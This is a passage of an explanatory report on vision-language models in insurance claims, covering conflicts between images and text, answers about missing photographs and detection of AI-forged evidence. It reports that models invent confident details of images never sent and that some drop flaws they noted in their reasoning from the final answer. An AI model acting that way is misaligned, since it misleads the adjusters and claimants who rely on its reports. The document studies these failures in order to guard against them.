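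Some models mention the problem in their reasoning but leave it out of the final response. Across the five models whose reasoning could be compared with their responses, 46% of the flaws mentioned in the reasoning were missing from the response. The share was 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 68% for Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision. An insurer that stores only the final response would lose these warnings.

Hua and colleagues found something similar inside smaller models. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal numbers to tell whether a picture and its caption matched. On one set of photographs, the classifiers were almost always right by the last layers. The information was there, but the models still often reported the wrong source. (A horse captioned as a car is an easier mismatch to detect than a dented door described as crushed.)

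Asking directly helps, though not reliably. Pezeshkpour and colleagues mixed matching and mismatched pairs in equal numbers and told the models to answer "mismatch" if the text and image disagreed. They tried three methods: a plain instruction, a prompt that led the model through the image and text step by step, and separate runs on the image and the text followed by a comparison. A model that always answered "mismatch" would score 50%. GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, had these results:

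| Task | Plain instruction | Step by step | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two points in a graph are connected | 67.6% | 58.6% | 81.3% |
| Shape of a mathematical function | 87.3% | 82.8% | 85.0% |
| Roots of a polynomial | 72.0% | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Science questions | 78.3% | 75.3% | 79.3% |
| Photographs with a description | 76.3% | 73.9% | 68.7% |

The last row is closest to an insurance claim. In that test, the mismatched descriptions had one spatial relation reversed, such as "above" instead of "below". Together with the reported F1 score, the 76.3% implies that GPT-4o caught about 80% of the mismatches but also raised a false alarm on about 28% of the matching pairs. If 50 of 1,000 claims contained a conflict, GPT-4o would, at the same rates, flag 40 of those 50 and 266 claims with no conflict.

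Running a model once on the photograph and once on the text can imitate the older arrangement of one image system and one text system, but only if the model can answer from each source alone. Llama 3.2 90B scored 10.2% on photographs with this method, far below what it would have scored by giving the same answer every time. An insurer that relies on separate runs should first check the photograph-only and text-only answers against known cases.

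*SIGNPOST-BENCH* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested conflicts within a single picture by changing the words on signs in street photographs and asking 20 models where each photograph was taken. When a sign showed a misleading place name, the median error rose from 282 km to 1,347 km, and on average every model's guesses moved towards the false place. Claim photographs can also contain text, such as a printed date or the name of a garage.

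The researchers asked two of the models to list the visual and written clues and decide whether they agreed. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 14.2% of the conflicts and GPT-4o mini 32.8%. A prompt that warned about possible conflicts raised Gemini's rate to 49.0% but lowered GPT-4o mini's to 19.3%. Neither model improved at both spotting conflicts and locating the photograph. Both models are old and cheap, so the exact rates matter less than the opposite effects of the same warning. An insurer would need to test any such warning on the model it uses.

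### Changing the order of the evidence

A model can give a different answer to the same photograph and written account when their order changes. In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) swapped the order of an attachment and a conflicting text, keeping the instructions first and the question last. The attachment was an image in some tests and a speech recording in others, and they told the models to answer from it. Every model followed the attachment more often when it came after the text, by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points.

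The largest change was in Idefics3, a model with 8 billion parameters. On one set of photographs, its answer matched the image 66.9% of the time when the image came first and 95.0% when it came last. Adding an instruction to prioritise the image in a conflict did not remove the effect of order. When the text agreed with the image or was unrelated to it, order usually made little difference.

Deng and colleagues had reported the opposite, that models rely more on text when it comes before the image. Li and colleagues later attributed this result to the instructions and a warning about unreliable text, which had moved along with the passage in the earlier experiment. When they repeated that arrangement with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, moving the image last lowered the share of answers that followed the image by 28.6 points. With the instructions and the warning fixed at the start, the same move raised that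 share by 9.5 points.

This also affects how to read the weights in the formula. Barua and colleagues always put the image before the text, the order that favours the text in the newer experiment. Qwen2.5-VL-3B appears in both studies, and part of the apparent preference for text in its weights may come from the text's position.

Li and colleagues suggest swapping the order of the image and the text, asking again, and reviewing the file if the answer changes. This check takes only one extra query, but it would miss many conflicts. On one set of photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the image's answer 28.3% of the time when the image came first and 45.0% when it came last. If nearly all the changes were toward the image's answer when the image came last, swapping the order would expose about one conflict in six. In more than half of the cases, the model would give the text's answer in both orders.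 A stable answer is therefore weak evidence that the photograph and the account agree.

### Gaps between the experiments and real claims

None of these experiments used real claim files. Most paired one picture with a short text that the researchers had written or altered to contradict it. A driver is more likely to write "he hit the side of my car" and attach four photographs, an estimate and a form. Because such a vague account is weaker evidence, the model might favor the photographs more often than it did in the tests. A detailed estimate from a garage could make it favor the text instead, especially if the estimate repeats the driver's mistake.

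The formula is also untested on the largest models. Barua and colleagues repeated their test on three models with 7, 9 and 12 billion parameters and found a similar fit, with an R² of 0.76 to 0.87. To test larger models, they would need the probability a model gives to each of two chosen answers. Ghosh and colleagues could not get these probabilities from the services that run GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so they counted the models' answers instead. Both models are already behind the best available.

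For an insurer, the most important omission in both studies is a way for the model to report the conflict. Barua and colleagues' score compares only two answers, and Ghosh and colleagues' prompt required a single one. A model that would have told an adjuster about the intact door had no way to do so. *CLASH* (2025), a test of contradictions between images and descriptions, does give the model that option, instructing it to reply that it cannot answer if the two conflict or essential information is missing.

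A test for motor insurance claims could require the model to classify the rear left door as "damaged", "intact", "not visible" or "sources disagree". It would need many files in which the photograph and the written account match, because otherwise a model that reported a conflict every time would get a perfect score. It should also keep "not visible" separate from "sources disagree", since a photograph of the front bumper doesn't contradict a written account of damage to the rear door.

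## Answers that do not depend on the image

A VLM can answer a question about a photograph it never received. Suppose a driver who scraped a pillar tries to upload a picture of her rear bumper, but the connection drops and the upload fails. The insurer's software still sends the model the question, "Which parts in the attached photograph have damage?" The model may reply that the bumper has a deep scratch on the left side. Scraping a pillar is likely to cause such a scratch, and the reply may be true, but the insurer cannot tell from it that there was no photograph. A model can also give an answer that barely depends on a photograph it did receive, which is harder to detect.

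An image-only damage detector can't run without a picture, so a failed upload normally produces an error. (If the software sends a black image instead, the detector will probably report no damage.)

### Descriptions of missing photographs

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) uses "mirage" to mean a confident description of an image that isn't there. The model invents the whole picture, whereas in an ordinary hallucination it adds a false detail to a real one.

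The Phantom-0 test has 200 questions across 20 categories. One example is "What is the license plate number shown?" Researchers sent each question without an image or any warning. GPT-5 then checked whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. On average, more than 60% of responses from models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did neither.

The models often invented very specific details. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a nonexistent crowd. When asked about a missing tissue slide, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle. A second model can expose an invented answer when the two disagree like this, but two models asked about a car that hit a pillar could easily invent the same scratched bumper.

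Instructions that businesses commonly use made the problem worse. When the researchers told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most described missing images 90% to 100% of the time. Consumer chat apps noticed a missing image more often than the same companies' models did through business interfaces, but both described missing images more often when the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1". An insurer's software could add such a line automatically, so it should take the number from a count of the files that actually arrived.

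The invented medical images tended to show serious illness. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing image, including a chest X-ray and a photograph of a mole. The model often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but diagnoses of disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, were more common in total. A missing car photograph could produce a similar bias towards reporting damage, since people rarely send insurers pictures of intact cars, but the researchers didn't test that.

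### Blank and wrong pictures

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models in *Detect Before You Leap*. They paired each question with the right picture, a black picture, a wrong picture of the same type and a wrong picture of a different type. They then asked the models to classify the picture before answering.

The table shows how often each model treated an unusable picture as usable. (Miah and colleagues report these failures as a share of all pictures, including the right ones, so the figures here are a third higher than theirs.)

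| Model | Ordinary question | Classifying the picture first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 15.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 99.6% | 79.5% |

The first column overstates the problem because the automated judge checked only for signs of uncertainty, so it counted even an accurate description of the wrong picture as a failure. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of judge with one that had information about what each picture showed. Across ten open models, failure rates were 70–98% with the first kind of judge and 45–88% with the second.

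Having a strong model classify the picture first is a safeguard that causes few false rejections. The overall accuracy figures imply that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 rejected fewer than 3% of the correct pictures. Classifying first helped the older Llama model much less.

A wrong picture is hardest to catch when it is the same type as the right one. Miah and colleagues also built a separate detector that compares the question with the picture before the VLM's answer is released. When they swapped one chest X-ray for another, the detector's main score was no better than chance at catching the swap. The equivalent for an insurer is a claim for a silver hatchback submitted with a photograph of someone else's. Checking the number plate would probably work better than asking the model whether the picture is relevant.

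### Why training can reward ignoring the picture

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to training, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the correct answer on examples that normally include the right picture. The model therefore never learns what to do when the picture is missing. It also gains little from using the picture when the question alone makes the answer easy to guess.

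Suppose every training question asks whether a car has damage, and the answer is "yes" 95% of the time. A model that ignores the photographs and always gives "yes" a probability of 95% has an average training loss of:

−(0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05) = 0.20

A model that uses every photograph and always assigns probability 1 to the correct answer has a loss of zero, so learning to use the photographs lowers the loss by only 0.20. If half the cars had no damage, it would lower the loss by 0.69.

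Fine-tuning a model on ordinary examples can make it more likely to answer questions about pictures it can't use. After Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model in Fullerton Health's system, on such examples, the share of unusable pictures that it answered as if they were valid rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. An insurer could get the same result by fine-tuning a model on past claims that all came with the right photographs.

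The researchers then added black pictures and wrong pictures to the training data, with a refusal as the correct answer. The failure rate fell to 6.1%, but the model also refused to answer 22.2% of questions about valid pictures, up from 1.6%. When they added only black pictures, the model learned to reject black pictures but still accepted 91.6% of the wrong pictures.

Telling the original model to answer directly, an ordinary formatting instruction, raised its failure rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. Software that accepts only a number or a part name could have a similar effect, because it gives the model no way to report a missing picture.

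### High test scores without any pictures

Asadi and colleagues also gave four models six standard visual tests with the pictures removed, and compared the scores with the models' normal ones:

mirage score = accuracy without pictures ÷ accuracy with pictures

Without the images, each model kept on average 70% to 80% of its normal accuracy. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of questions correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score, the ratio of the two, was 71%.

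Researchers trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray test, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same test, it scored higher than every leading VLM in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written, which would not help diagnose a real patient.

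These scores show that many answers can be guessed from the questions alone, but not that a model ignores the pictures it receives. A claims handler who reads "reversed into a pillar" can guess that the rear bumper is damaged, but she will still look at the photograph if she has one. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this limit: "We do not claim that models never use images".

Part of the image-free score is also luck. One of the six tests consists of yes/no questions, so random guessing would get half of them right. If a model scored 80% with the images, guessing without them would give it a mirage score of 62.5%.

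Luck also affects the method that Asadi and colleagues propose for cleaning up tests. It removes every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the picture. Ahmed and colleagues tried this rule with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions. Five models guessing at random would have flagged 69.9%. (GPT-5.5 often returned nothing, which lowered the count.)

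In the same experiment, the pictures raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on which of ten kinds of question was asked. An insurer therefore needs to measure the gain on its own questions.

One result suggests that models rely on the text even when they have the picture. After Asadi and colleagues cleaned MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 answered only 15.4% of the remaining questions correctly with the pictures. Those questions have at most five options, so random guessing should score at least 20%. The text usually suggests a wrong answer to these questions, and GPT-5.1 may still have been choosing it. The questions may also be harder, though difficulty alone wouldn't normally push a score below chance.

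### Blurring the part that matters

A better test of whether a model uses a picture is to change the picture and see whether the answer changes. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, used software to find the part of each picture that a question asked about, blurred it, and measured how much the model's probabilities moved. Zhang calls this measure the Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI). When there are only two possible answers, it is:

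VSI = p₁ × ln(p₁ ÷ q₁) + p₂ × ln(p₂ ÷ q₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two answers before the blur, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities after it. This measure is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the probabilities don't change, and Zhang treats anything below 0.05 as insensitive.

The invented examples below are for the question "Is the door dented or intact?"

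| Chance of "dented" before blur | After blur | VSI | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 0.01 | Still "dented" |
| 90% | 60% | 0.23 | Still "dented" |
| 52% | 48% | 0.003 | Changes to "intact" |

The second answer counts as sensitive even though it stays the same, and the third counts as insensitive even though it changes. A drop in confidence from 90% to 78% falls almost exactly on the 0.05 threshold, so an "insensitive" model's confidence may still have dropped noticeably.

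Zhang tested six open models on three sets of questions and found that 40% to 97% of the answers did not depend on the image, with the share varying by model and question set. The models tended to give such answers for the same pictures (average rank correlation 0.40), so asking a second model is a weaker check than it seems.

Zhang then tested whether the models had detected the blur, using 83 pictures where Qwen3-VL-8B had barely reacted to it. Simple classifiers trained on the output of each model's vision encoder distinguished blurred pictures from clear ones 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models' most likely answers changed on only 2% to 11% of those pictures. Zhang concludes that the encoder picks up the change and the language model fails to use it.

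The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because a classifier can detect soft edges without being able to detect a dent in a door. Its success therefore doesn't show that the encoder captured the detail the question depends on. Zhang also chose the pictures because one model's probabilities had hardly changed, so it is unsurprising that the same model rarely changed its answer. That objection is weaker for the other five models, although they tend to be insensitive to the same pictures.

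An answer that doesn't change when part of the image is blurred can also be right. A blurred dent may still look like a dent. If the question is whether a picture contains a spoon, and it doesn't, blurring part of the table shouldn't change the answer.

Answers that were less sensitive to the image weren't always less accurate. On one set of questions, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of its least sensitive fifth of answers wrong and none of its most sensitive fifth. On another set, it got 15% of the least sensitive fifth wrong and 25% of the most sensitive fifth. An insurer would have to check which pattern holds for its own photographs before using VSI to decide which answers to review.

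### Why blurring the whole picture gives a different result

Qwen3-VL-8B was clearly using the pictures, since only 6% of its answers were insensitive when Zhang blurred the whole picture, compared with 41.5% when Zhang blurred only the relevant part.

The most likely explanation is that a partial blur leaves a lot of evidence visible. If someone blurs a dented door, the model can still infer the damage from the broken mirror above it and the debris on the road. Blurring the whole photograph removes those clues too, but it also produces an unusual picture, which could shift the probabilities for reasons unrelated to the door.

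For an insurance claim, the partial blur is often the more relevant test. A model that infers the dent from the mirror and the debris is using the photograph, but the insurer is paying for damage to the door, so the model's answer should depend on the door itself.

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) also blurred whole pictures, in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects disappeared. On average across twelve sets of questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer at every step 28.7% of the time, Qwen2.5-VL-3B 32.2% and a LLaVA model 48.1%. These figures are much higher than Zhang's 6%, partly because Zhou and colleagues counted answers rather than changes in probability. As the dented-door example shows, the probabilities can change a lot without changing the answer.

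Part of this stability could come from a default answer. On yes/no questions about whether an object was present, about half the answers stayed the same at every blur step, and 93.3% of those were correct. A model that answers "no" whenever it can't detect the object would produce a similar pattern. Its correct "no" answers on clear pictures would stay correct as the blur increased, even if they had been based on a careful analysis of those pictures.

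### Counts that follow expectation

The clearest evidence that models overlook what is in a picture comes from tests that alter one familiar detail. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo and a row to chessboards, among other changes. They then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, to count features such as the legs, stripes and rows.

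All five models answered every question about the original pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched what people would expect, such as four legs for a dog shown with five. Their accuracy on altered car logos was 0.44%, perhaps because the logos were small in the photographs.

Removing the background more than doubled the average accuracy, to 38.14%, which suggests that the background helps trigger the expected answer. Asking the models to check their work barely helped. Repeating the experiment gave nearly identical results.

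Zhou and colleagues used matching pairs of these pictures to look inside three small models. They use the term "visual ignorance" for cases where a model represents the evidence it needs but doesn't use it to answer. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 normal pictures, and in 131 of those cases it gave the same number for the altered version. In about half of the cases where it gave the expected number instead of the correct one, a classifier could still read the correct number from the middle layers of the language model. This is stronger evidence than Zhang's encoder test, because the classifier recovered the right answer instead of just detecting a blur.

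The researchers also copied the model's internal state for an altered picture into its run on the normal one. Copying from the early and middle layers had little effect, while copying from the last third of the layers pushed the output towards the count in the altered picture. The correct count can therefore be present in the middle layers and still be overridden by the expected one before the model answers.

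Training on altered pictures improves accuracy, but perhaps only on the details the training covers. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), training on drawings of animals with varying numbers of legs raised two Qwen models' accuracy on altered animals from 0% to 22–35%. The gains on other altered objects were smaller and less consistent.

### Tests on newer models

*CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 models and found that average accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal pictures to 49.5% on altered ones. The wrong answers clustered on the expected number, so poor counting alone doesn't explain the drop.

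The size of the effect depends on the subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy at counting fell from 93.2% on the original pictures to 15.1% on edited ones, and 84.5% of its answers to the edited pictures gave the count that would normally be expected. On industrial pictures, it was more accurate on the edited versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%). Car damage could follow either pattern. A model might overlook a missing wing mirror because cars normally have two, or find it easily because the broken mount looks unusual.

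*HumanSightBench*, published in November 2026, shows an example in which GPT-6 Astra and three other recent models all gave an answer that matched what one would expect better than what the picture showed. The researchers chose the example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common the error is. Kelly and colleagues tested even newer models in their exam and attributed most of the mistakes to visual perception. But they left every picture in place, so their results can't distinguish a model that misread a picture from one that hardly used it.

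### Checks before an insurer relies on a model

A single answer can't show whether the model used the image. As *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out, that has to be inferred by comparing the model's answers with and without the image. An insurer can run such comparisons on old claims before using a model on new ones.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that each file arrived and opens | Failed uploads and black pictures | A photograph of the wrong car |
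| Ask the question without the photograph | Invented descriptions, and questions that give away the answer | Whether the model uses photographs it does receive |
| Blur the relevant part | Answers that don't depend on that part | Answers that rightly rely on the rest of the picture |
| Alter the key detail | Answers that follow expectation | Errors on details that nobody altered |

Ordinary software should do the first check, because a VLM may describe a photograph that never arrived. The software can count the files, open each one and reject any picture that is a single colour.

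The second check needs a balanced set of claims. Suppose 90 of 100 old claims involved a damaged bumper. A model that always answers "damaged" would score 90% without photographs, so a score of 93% with photographs would be weak evidence that a model used them. If half the bumpers were intact, the model that always answers "damaged" would score 50% without photographs. The insurer should also leave out the driver's written account, which could reveal the answer.

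A test that removes the image should leave the question unchanged. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the picture was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. A test with that instruction would underestimate how well the model can answer from the question's wording alone.

For the blur check, a person should also look at the blurred photograph. If she can still see the dent, it is reasonable for the model's answer to stay the same. If she can't, and nothing else in the picture shows what happened to the door, the right answer is "not visible", and a model that still confidently reports a dent is relying on something other than the door.

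The last check is the most direct, because it uses the same question with two photographs that have different right answers, such as a car with a dent and the same car without it. An editor can remove the dent from a photograph, but the edit may leave traces that affect the model's answer. Many insurers could instead use a garage's photographs from before and after the repair, although the angle and lighting will probably differ. The model should pass only if it gets both photographs right, since a model that always reports a dent will get one of the two right.

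Passing still doesn't prove that the model found the dent in the right place. *HumanSightBench* shows a case where a model answered correctly but marked the wrong part of the picture as its evidence. Asking the model to draw a box around the dent in the first photograph would expose that error.

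## Forged photographs and documents

A model can locate a dent correctly and still help a false claim succeed, because the photograph may be forged. "Deep dent in the rear left door" can accurately describe a forged picture even if the car has no such dent. An image-only damage detector has the same weakness, since it can outline a generated dent as easily as a real one.

*Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, points out that many transactions now rely on pictures of things instead of the things themselves. Banks accept images of cheques, employers repay expenses from photographed receipts, and insurers pay for damage they have seen only in photographs. Recent image generators can fabricate such pictures.

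### Four kinds of false evidence

| Kind | Example | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Generated image | A picture of a crushed bumper on a car that never had an accident | Inspecting the car |
| Edited genuine image | A photograph of the driver's own car with a dent added | The original file |
| Reused image | A real photograph of damage that an insurer has already paid for | A match with the earlier claim |
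| Fabricated paperwork | An invoice for a repair that no garage did | Asking the garage |

Submitted files can also contain text meant to influence the model that reads them.

Editing a photograph no longer takes professional skill. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* warns that someone could edit a picture of an undamaged car to show realistic damage, choosing its location and severity.

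A tool that works on one kind of forgery may be useless against another. A detector of AI-generated images will probably not flag a reused photograph, because the photograph itself is genuine. *TGIF2*, by Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, reports that tools for locating edits can find an object pasted into a photograph but struggle when a generator has redrawn the whole picture. Detectors of generated images can recognise a redrawn picture but can't show where the edit is. A claims handler could therefore learn that software has redrawn a photograph without learning whether the damage it shows is real.

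### How much fraud insurers find

British insurers publish figures for fraud of all kinds, but the figures don't show how much of it involves AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Fraud in UK Topped £1B in 2024* (2025), the Association of British Insurers counted at least 98,400 fraudulent claims in 2024, worth £1.16 billion, including 51,700 motor claims. Insurers detected these cases, but not all of them were necessarily proven in court.

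Aviva (2026), a large British insurer, reported "a growing number" of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance, but gave no count. It recorded more than 18,400 suspect claims in 2025, worth £233 million. This total is a record, but it is also the first to include Direct Line, which Aviva bought that year. Aviva did not say how many cases of fraud were proven, only that prison and suspended sentences totalled more than 37 years. In one case that ended in convictions, fraudsters deliberately caused a collision and made claims worth £470,000.

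*AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), an AI-written summary on the OECD's incident monitor, wrongly attributes more than £230 million of claims to fake accident scenes and documents made with AI. Aviva's announcement does not attribute any amount to AI, and much of the fraud it describes is ordinary exaggeration of repair costs and injuries. Figures from companies that sell detection software also need checking, because those companies benefit if the problem looks large.

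### Tests on damage photographs

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested whether people and VLMs could recognise generated evidence. They collected 200 genuine photographs of the kind people submit in disputes, such as pictures of car damage and receipts, and had six image generators recreate each one. Each of 136 people without forensic training judged 20 pictures, half of them generated, while four VLMs judged all 1,400.

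| Who judged | Generated pictures caught | Genuine pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People, all pictures | 65.4% | 35.8% |
| People, car damage only | 72.2% | 38.0% |
| People, receipts and lists only | 70.9% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, all pictures | 57.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1, all pictures | 32.2% | 0% |

The other two VLMs didn't reject any genuine photographs either, but 200 photographs are too few to rule out false alarms. A model that wrongly rejected 1.5% of genuine photographs would still have about a 5% chance of accepting all 200.

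Detection rates also varied widely by generator. People caught 93.0% of the pictures from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Gemini 3 Pro Image. The VLMs caught an average of 5.9% of the Gemini pictures. A forger can choose the generator whose pictures are caught least often, so the averages overstate the protection against forgery. Newer generators and VLMs have since appeared, so the exact rates will have changed.

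The VLMs' stated confidence was misleading. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 out of 7, but 29% of the time when it rated it 7. The VLMs' answers were still useful for ranking pictures. Tan and colleagues combined each verdict with its confidence to rank the pictures by how likely they were to be generated. Gemini 3 Flash's answers placed a generated picture above a genuine one 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people's answers. An insurer could use such a ranking to catch more forgeries, but it would also flag more genuine pictures.

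Asking several VLMs adds less protection than it would if their errors were independent. All four VLMs tested missed the same 38.8% of generated pictures, compared with the roughly 10% expected from independent errors. People made different mistakes. For example, all four VLMs judged a generated picture of burnt toast with fresh tomatoes to be real, but a participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way. Still, both the people and the VLMs were wrong on 15.2% of the pictures.

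Three dedicated detectors did even worse, and the best caught only 9.2% of the generated pictures. These detectors date from 2020 to 2023, so their results are little evidence of how newer ones perform.

### Tests on receipts and bank statements

Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, tested six newer detectors on 545 photographs of documents, 545 ordinary photographs, and generated versions of both. They set each detector to reject 5% of the genuine pictures. The best one, DDA, caught 72.7% of the generated ordinary photographs but only 59.4% of the generated documents. It caught 22.9% of the documents that the generator FLUX.1-dev had changed only slightly.

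Generated documents are hard to detect partly because most of a document is blank paper, which holds few traces of the generator. Many detectors examine only a square from the middle of the image, but Fu and colleagues found that areas with more text gave better evidence. An insurer could have its detector examine the printed lines of a receipt instead of the centre of the image.

VLMs can also check whether a receipt makes sense. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested five VLMs on 935 receipts generated with OpenAI's tools and 300 genuine ones.

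| Who judged | Generated receipts caught | Genuine receipts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| 30 people | 77.0% | 12.0% |

Grok 4 has the highest detection rate but is useless as a detector because it rejected nearly every receipt, real or fake. The figures for people are estimates because nobody asked the participants whether a receipt was fake. Instead, the researchers counted a realism score of 3 or less out of 5 as a rejection. Counting a score of 4 as well would raise people's detection rate to 93.1% and their false alarm rate to 30.7%.

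The best models did well at identifying generated receipts largely because the sums were wrong. The image generator drew plausible digits without calculating the totals, and Claude reported a wrong sum on 97.2% of the generated receipts. If the items come to $24.74 and the subtotal is $24.99, the error is noticeable only when someone adds up the items. Ordinary software can also check the addition, but misreading one digit would make a genuine receipt fail.

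Arithmetic will become a weaker clue as generators improve. When the researchers left out detections based only on arithmetic, Claude's F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.918, so it also relied on other clues, such as implausible addresses. A newer test used OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 to alter totals, dates and transaction numbers on more than 3,000 documents. According to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*, people correctly identified the fakes only 50.1% of the time.

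Professional experience doesn't guarantee better results. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026), three experienced loan reviewers examined bank statements, payslips and tax forms in which AI had replaced the real owner's identity. The reviewers didn't know that every file was forged. Only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%) cited a real sign of the edit, and all 14 involved mismatched account or taxpayer numbers. The reviewers also said some statements looked edited, but the features they pointed to were also in the originals.

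The mismatches were there to find. In 101 of the 132 files, an identifier disagreed with another one in the same file or elsewhere in the application. Software that compared the numbers could have flagged many of these, although a more careful forgery might contain no mismatch. With three reviewers and no genuine files, the study can't give a general detection rate or a false alarm rate. (This study and the receipt test both have authors linked to Scam.ai, a company with an interest in selling detection.)

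Some specialists think the danger is exaggerated. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found that generators could imitate the look of an identity document but not the structural and forensic features that prove it authentic. That protects a bank only if it checks those features. ICAEW, an accountants' institute, quotes a sceptic who says, "I’ve yet to see an AI‑generated receipt that would genuinely fool me." This is weak evidence, because someone fooled by a receipt would probably not know it. The sceptic argues more convincingly that businesses should have had proper review of expenses in place before AI made forgery easier.

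### Why most alerts can be false

If forged claims are as rare as the failing roofs in the earlier example, even a good detector can accuse more honest customers than forgers. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, 2% of them forged, and its detector catches 90% of forgeries but also flags 5% of genuine claims:

true alerts = 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.90 = 180

false alerts = 10,000 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 490

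Only 27% of the 670 alerts are correct, and 20 forged claims go undetected. These results assume that 2% of claims are forged, since none of the insurers' figures gives the real share. If only 0.5% were forged, about 8% of the alerts would be correct.

The next table applies rates from the tests to the same 10,000 claims, 2% of which are forged. It shows the effect of those rates but doesn't rank the detectors, because the tests used different pictures.

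| Rates from | True alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash on receipts | 161 | 225 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 on receipts | 194 | 686 | 22% |
| DDA on documents | 119 | 490 | 20% |
| People on car damage | 144 | 3,724 | 4% |

Claude catches 33 more forgeries than Gemini but also raises 461 more false alarms. The extra detections may be worth the false alarms if an insurer responds to an alert with a quick phone call to the garage, but the false alarms would be very hard to defend if it responds by refusing the claim.

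A second check helps most when its errors have different causes from those of the first. In the first example, a second detector with the same rates but independent errors would confirm 162 of the true alerts and about 25 of the false ones, so 87% of the remaining alerts would be correct. A second VLM is unlikely to do that well, because VLMs tend to miss the same pictures. Phoning the garage is much closer to an independent check.

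### Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

A false alert can cost an honest customer the whole payment. Aviva describes rejecting entire home claims after finding that the customer had exaggerated one part. If an insurer did the same after a false alert about one photograph, the driver who scraped a pillar would lose all of her $1,440.

Sarah Durkin, director of investigations at a British claims firm, worries that genuine claim footage is being dismissed as AI-generated (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*). In *How AI is changing insurance fraud and the ways investigators catch it* (2026), she also describes criminals fabricating identities and evidence.

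In the test by Tan and colleagues, people who wrongly rejected real receipts often pointed to creases, warped paper or crooked text, which are normal on a receipt that has been in someone's pocket. Telling people to look harder for flaws could lead them to reject more real receipts. Tan and colleagues recommend training people to distinguish ordinary imperfections from signs of AI generation.

Honest customers may also submit AI-altered images. *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters* (Hughes, 2026) raises this risk as more people turn to chatbots for help with claims. For example, a driver might ask a chatbot to brighten a dark photograph, and the chatbot might also redraw the dent. A detector could then correctly flag the picture as altered by AI, even though the damage was real and the driver did not mean to deceive anyone.

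An insurer should therefore treat an alert as a reason to ask for more evidence. The insurer could tell the driver which photograph is in doubt and let her send the original file or bring in the car. Reviewers would then also have other evidence to consider, when they might otherwise rely too much on the alert.

### What provenance checks can establish

Provenance is the record of where a file came from and what has happened to it since. The strongest record starts when someone takes the photograph. A signed-capture app calculates a hash, a short code that depends on every part of the file, and signs it with a secret key. The insurer recalculates the hash and checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone has changed even one pixel, the hashes won't match. Resizing the photograph also changes the hash, so the insurer has to check the signature before its software resizes the file.

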